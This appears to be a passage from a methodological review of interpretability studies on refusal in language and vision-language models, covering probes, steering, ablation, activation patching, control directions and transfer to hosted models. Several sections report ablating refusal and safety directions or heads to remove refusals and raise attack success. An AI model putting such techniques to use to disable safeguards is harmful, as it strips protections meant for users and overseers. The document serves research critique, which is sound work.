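Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters and that significance doesn't. Three models are too few to establish this. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so the effect could be as large as the one in the 7B model. The Llama interval excludes such a reduction, but Llama fell into repetition on 13% of the exchanges in that test, with or without the ablation.

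Vision-language models show similar gaps between detecting a concept and controlling behaviour. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found that directions which detected compositional harm almost perfectly did not control refusal. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports attempts to make three models see an object in a different colour. Directions taken directly from probes succeeded 3.7% of the time in two models and 61.1% in the third, while directions based on group averages succeeded at least 84.7% of the time in all three. According to *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), one common method for reading visual concepts from hidden states is also very poor at steering them.

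The models may still use what the probes detect. In the invented model, an earlier layer might compute B from A, and steering A after that layer would have no effect. A failed intervention is therefore evidence only about the direction the researchers changed, at the layers where they changed it.

### What should an intervention beat?

The usual control, a random direction of the same length, is a weak one. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so a random push of length 10 moves the state by only about 0.16 along a direction that affects refusal.

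Two pushes of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker instead compare directions at the same side effect, which they measure on ordinary sentences that have nothing to do with the concept. If $p_0$ is the model's next-token distribution for a sentence $x$ and $p_T$ is the distribution under steering, the side effect is the average divergence

$$K = \text{mean}_x\, \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

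They chose a strength for each direction that gave the same $K$, and so the same side effects on ordinary sentences. Steering the three models towards "unknown" on questions they answered wrongly and inconsistently raised the share they declined by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same $K$ raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Equal side effects on ordinary sentences don't guarantee equal disruption of the task itself, but matching them makes the comparison much fairer than matching the directions' lengths.

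Directions with an unrelated meaning are another useful control. Frank ablated directions for sentiment and formality as well as a random one. He reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusal in every model, so its effect should equal the original refusal rate. In percentage points, the largest changes from any control direction were:

| Model | Original refusal rate | Largest change from a control |
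|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 4.2 | 4.2 |

In Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a control direction changed the refusal rate at least as much as removing every refusal would. These models refused only three and two of the 48 prompts to begin with, so we can learn little about them from the comparison. The table shows refusal removed completely in Qwen3-8B, but that result came from a direction computed for a single topic. A direction computed from eight topics lowered refusal by only four or five points.

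### Pushing a state out of range

A successful intervention can also create hidden states that no real input produces, and the model's response to them may not show how it handles ordinary states. When Galeone and colleagues steered too strongly, Gemma repeated the word "Paris" endlessly. The useful steering strength was 15 for Gemma, 5 for Qwen and 1 for Llama, so a strength that is moderate in one model can be extreme in another.

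Ablation can do this too. Frank's formula subtracts $\alpha$ times a state's component along the direction, so $\alpha = 1$ would remove that component exactly. He tested strengths from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. Most refusals remained at $\alpha = 2$, which turns a component of 3 into −3, but they disappeared at $\alpha = 8$, which turns it into −21.

Qwen3-8B then often gave false answers. Of 96 responses across all strengths, 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. A count of refusals alone would have suggested complete success. Frank concludes that the direction also carries factual knowledge about the topic. The extreme strength might be another reason for the errors, although when a safety direction was ablated in the same model, no responses described the wrong event.

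In vision-language models, even exact ablation may move a hidden state outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. D'Incà and colleagues found that any image, safe or unsafe, can have a large component along the refusal direction. If, for example, this component is between 4 and 6 for ordinary image inputs, ablation sets it to 0, a value that none of them has. Setting the component to its average for harmless image inputs would be a milder test.

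The effect of an intervention can also depend on the prompt. *TRAPSBench* (2026) reports steering Qwen3-VL-8B with directions that represent missing evidence. Under the standard prompt, the model declined 0% of answerable questions without steering and 1% with it. Under a guided prompt, steering raised the share from 11% to 54%. Researchers who used only the standard prompt might have concluded that the directions had no effect.

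### Parts that work together

Activation patching uses states from real runs, which avoids some of these problems, but its results can depend on the rest of the model. Suppose two attention heads both signal harm and either one is enough to make the model refuse. If researchers replace one head's output in a refused run with its output from an answered run, the model still refuses, and the head looks unimportant. If they copy the same head's output from the refused run into the answered run, the model refuses, and the head looks decisive.

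Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between these two results measures an interaction. Let $Y(i, j)$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. Here $i$ is 1 if the head has its output from the refused run and 0 if it has its output from the answered run, and $j$ says the same about the rest of the model. The interaction is the head's effect in the refused run minus its effect in the answered run:

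$$[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)] - [Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)].$$

For the two redundant heads, this difference is $0 - 1 = -1$. If the model refused only when both heads signalled harm, the difference would be $1 - 0 = +1$, because either head would appear decisive in the refused run but have no apparent effect in the answered one.

Such interactions occur in real networks. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small help it choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th when the researchers patched in one direction, but between 15th and 128th when they patched in the other. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation between the two rankings of all heads was only 0.15.

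The rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a task where the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The same reasoning supports the tracing experiment by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, who changed one word or one region of an image and got similar results in both directions. Patching between a text-only run and a run with an image is riskier, because the image adds hundreds of tokens that can change almost everything else in the network.

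Because heads interact, their individual effects also don't add up. In GPT-2 small, ablating 26 important heads harmed performance more than ablating all 144. In Zheng and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5, ablating 32 safety heads barely raised attack success, while ablating 64 raised it a lot, a pattern that backup heads could produce.

### Several directions, one effect

Steering can't identify the direction a model normally uses, because many directions may have the same effect, as the refusal cones in text-only models show. In the invented model, adding $(3, 1)$ or $(-3, 1)$ raises B by the same amount, so a large enough multiple of either makes the model refuse, even though their cosine similarity is −0.8. Neither result shows that refusal depends on B alone.

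Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions with a low cosine similarity can still affect each other. In Qwen3-8B, Frank measured a similarity of about 0.05 between the political and safety directions, but ablating the safety direction also removed political censorship.

The measured similarity between two directions can be wrong when it comes from too few prompts. Frank measured a similarity of 0.83 between the two directions in Yi-1.5-9B when he used eight pairs of prompts for the safety direction, but only 0.06 when he used 120 pairs. He recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons. Joad and colleagues used 32 per category for their 11 refusal directions, so the exact similarities between those directions may be unreliable.

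### From open models to hosted ones

All these methods need access to the network's internal states. Outside researchers have that access only for open models, which they can download. Hosted models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, return little beyond their answers, so this literature covers only their behaviour. The hidden-state evidence comes mostly from open models with roughly 7 to 30 billion parameters.

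Similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. Adding a blank image makes both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more borderline requests. Even if researchers traced this to a shift in Qwen3-VL's hidden states, Claude's extra refusals might come from different safety training or from a filter outside the model.

How well findings transfer between open models gives a rough idea of what to expect. Frank applied a direction from Qwen3-8B to GLM-4-9B and found that it had no effect, but this test was almost bound to fail, because nothing makes separately trained networks store the same information in the same components. Sadeghi and Becker used ordinary text to fit a linear map between the hidden states of two models before transferring probes and steering directions. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. The steering directions kept 44% to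 93% of their effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

Most of those cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, and part of the loss may come from the map. Still, the results suggest that models are more alike in what researchers can detect in them than in how they can be controlled. If so, it is safer to assume that a hosted model represents harm than that the same kind of shift stops it from refusing.

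Behavioural tests can also be unreliable. Frank used an online service to test whether 46 models censored questions about China more than equivalent questions about other countries. Kimi K2's gap fell from 88 points with eight prompts of each kind to 9 points with 32, while the gap for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 to +74. Eight models returned too many errors to score, in some cases possibly because a filter had blocked the request.

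Open models may be most useful for finding predictions that researchers can test without access to a model's internals. In Qwen3-VL, larger blank images raised refusal further, while harmless filler text of the same length did not. If a hosted model showed the same pattern, an explanation based on visual tokens would be more plausible for that model. To confirm the mechanism, the developer would still have to examine the hidden states or let others do so.

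### Questions for reading a new paper

- Which groups of inputs did the researchers compare, at which token and layer, and how do the groups differ apart from harm?
- Does the probe work on kinds of harm and sources of pictures that were absent from its training data? How well does the same method do with shuffled labels?
- Among harmful requests in the same format, does the signal distinguish those the model refuses from those it answers?
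- Does the intervention beat directions with an unrelated meaning at the same side effect?
- What do the changed answers contain: refusals, harmful help, false statements or nonsense?
- Does the model still answer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous?
- After the intervention, do the hidden states stay within the range that ordinary image inputs produce?
- If the researchers patched states between runs, did they try both directions?
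- Did they choose the layer, strength and judge before the final test, and did the result hold in models they hadn't used to develop the method?
- Which claims about hosted models rest on behaviour alone?
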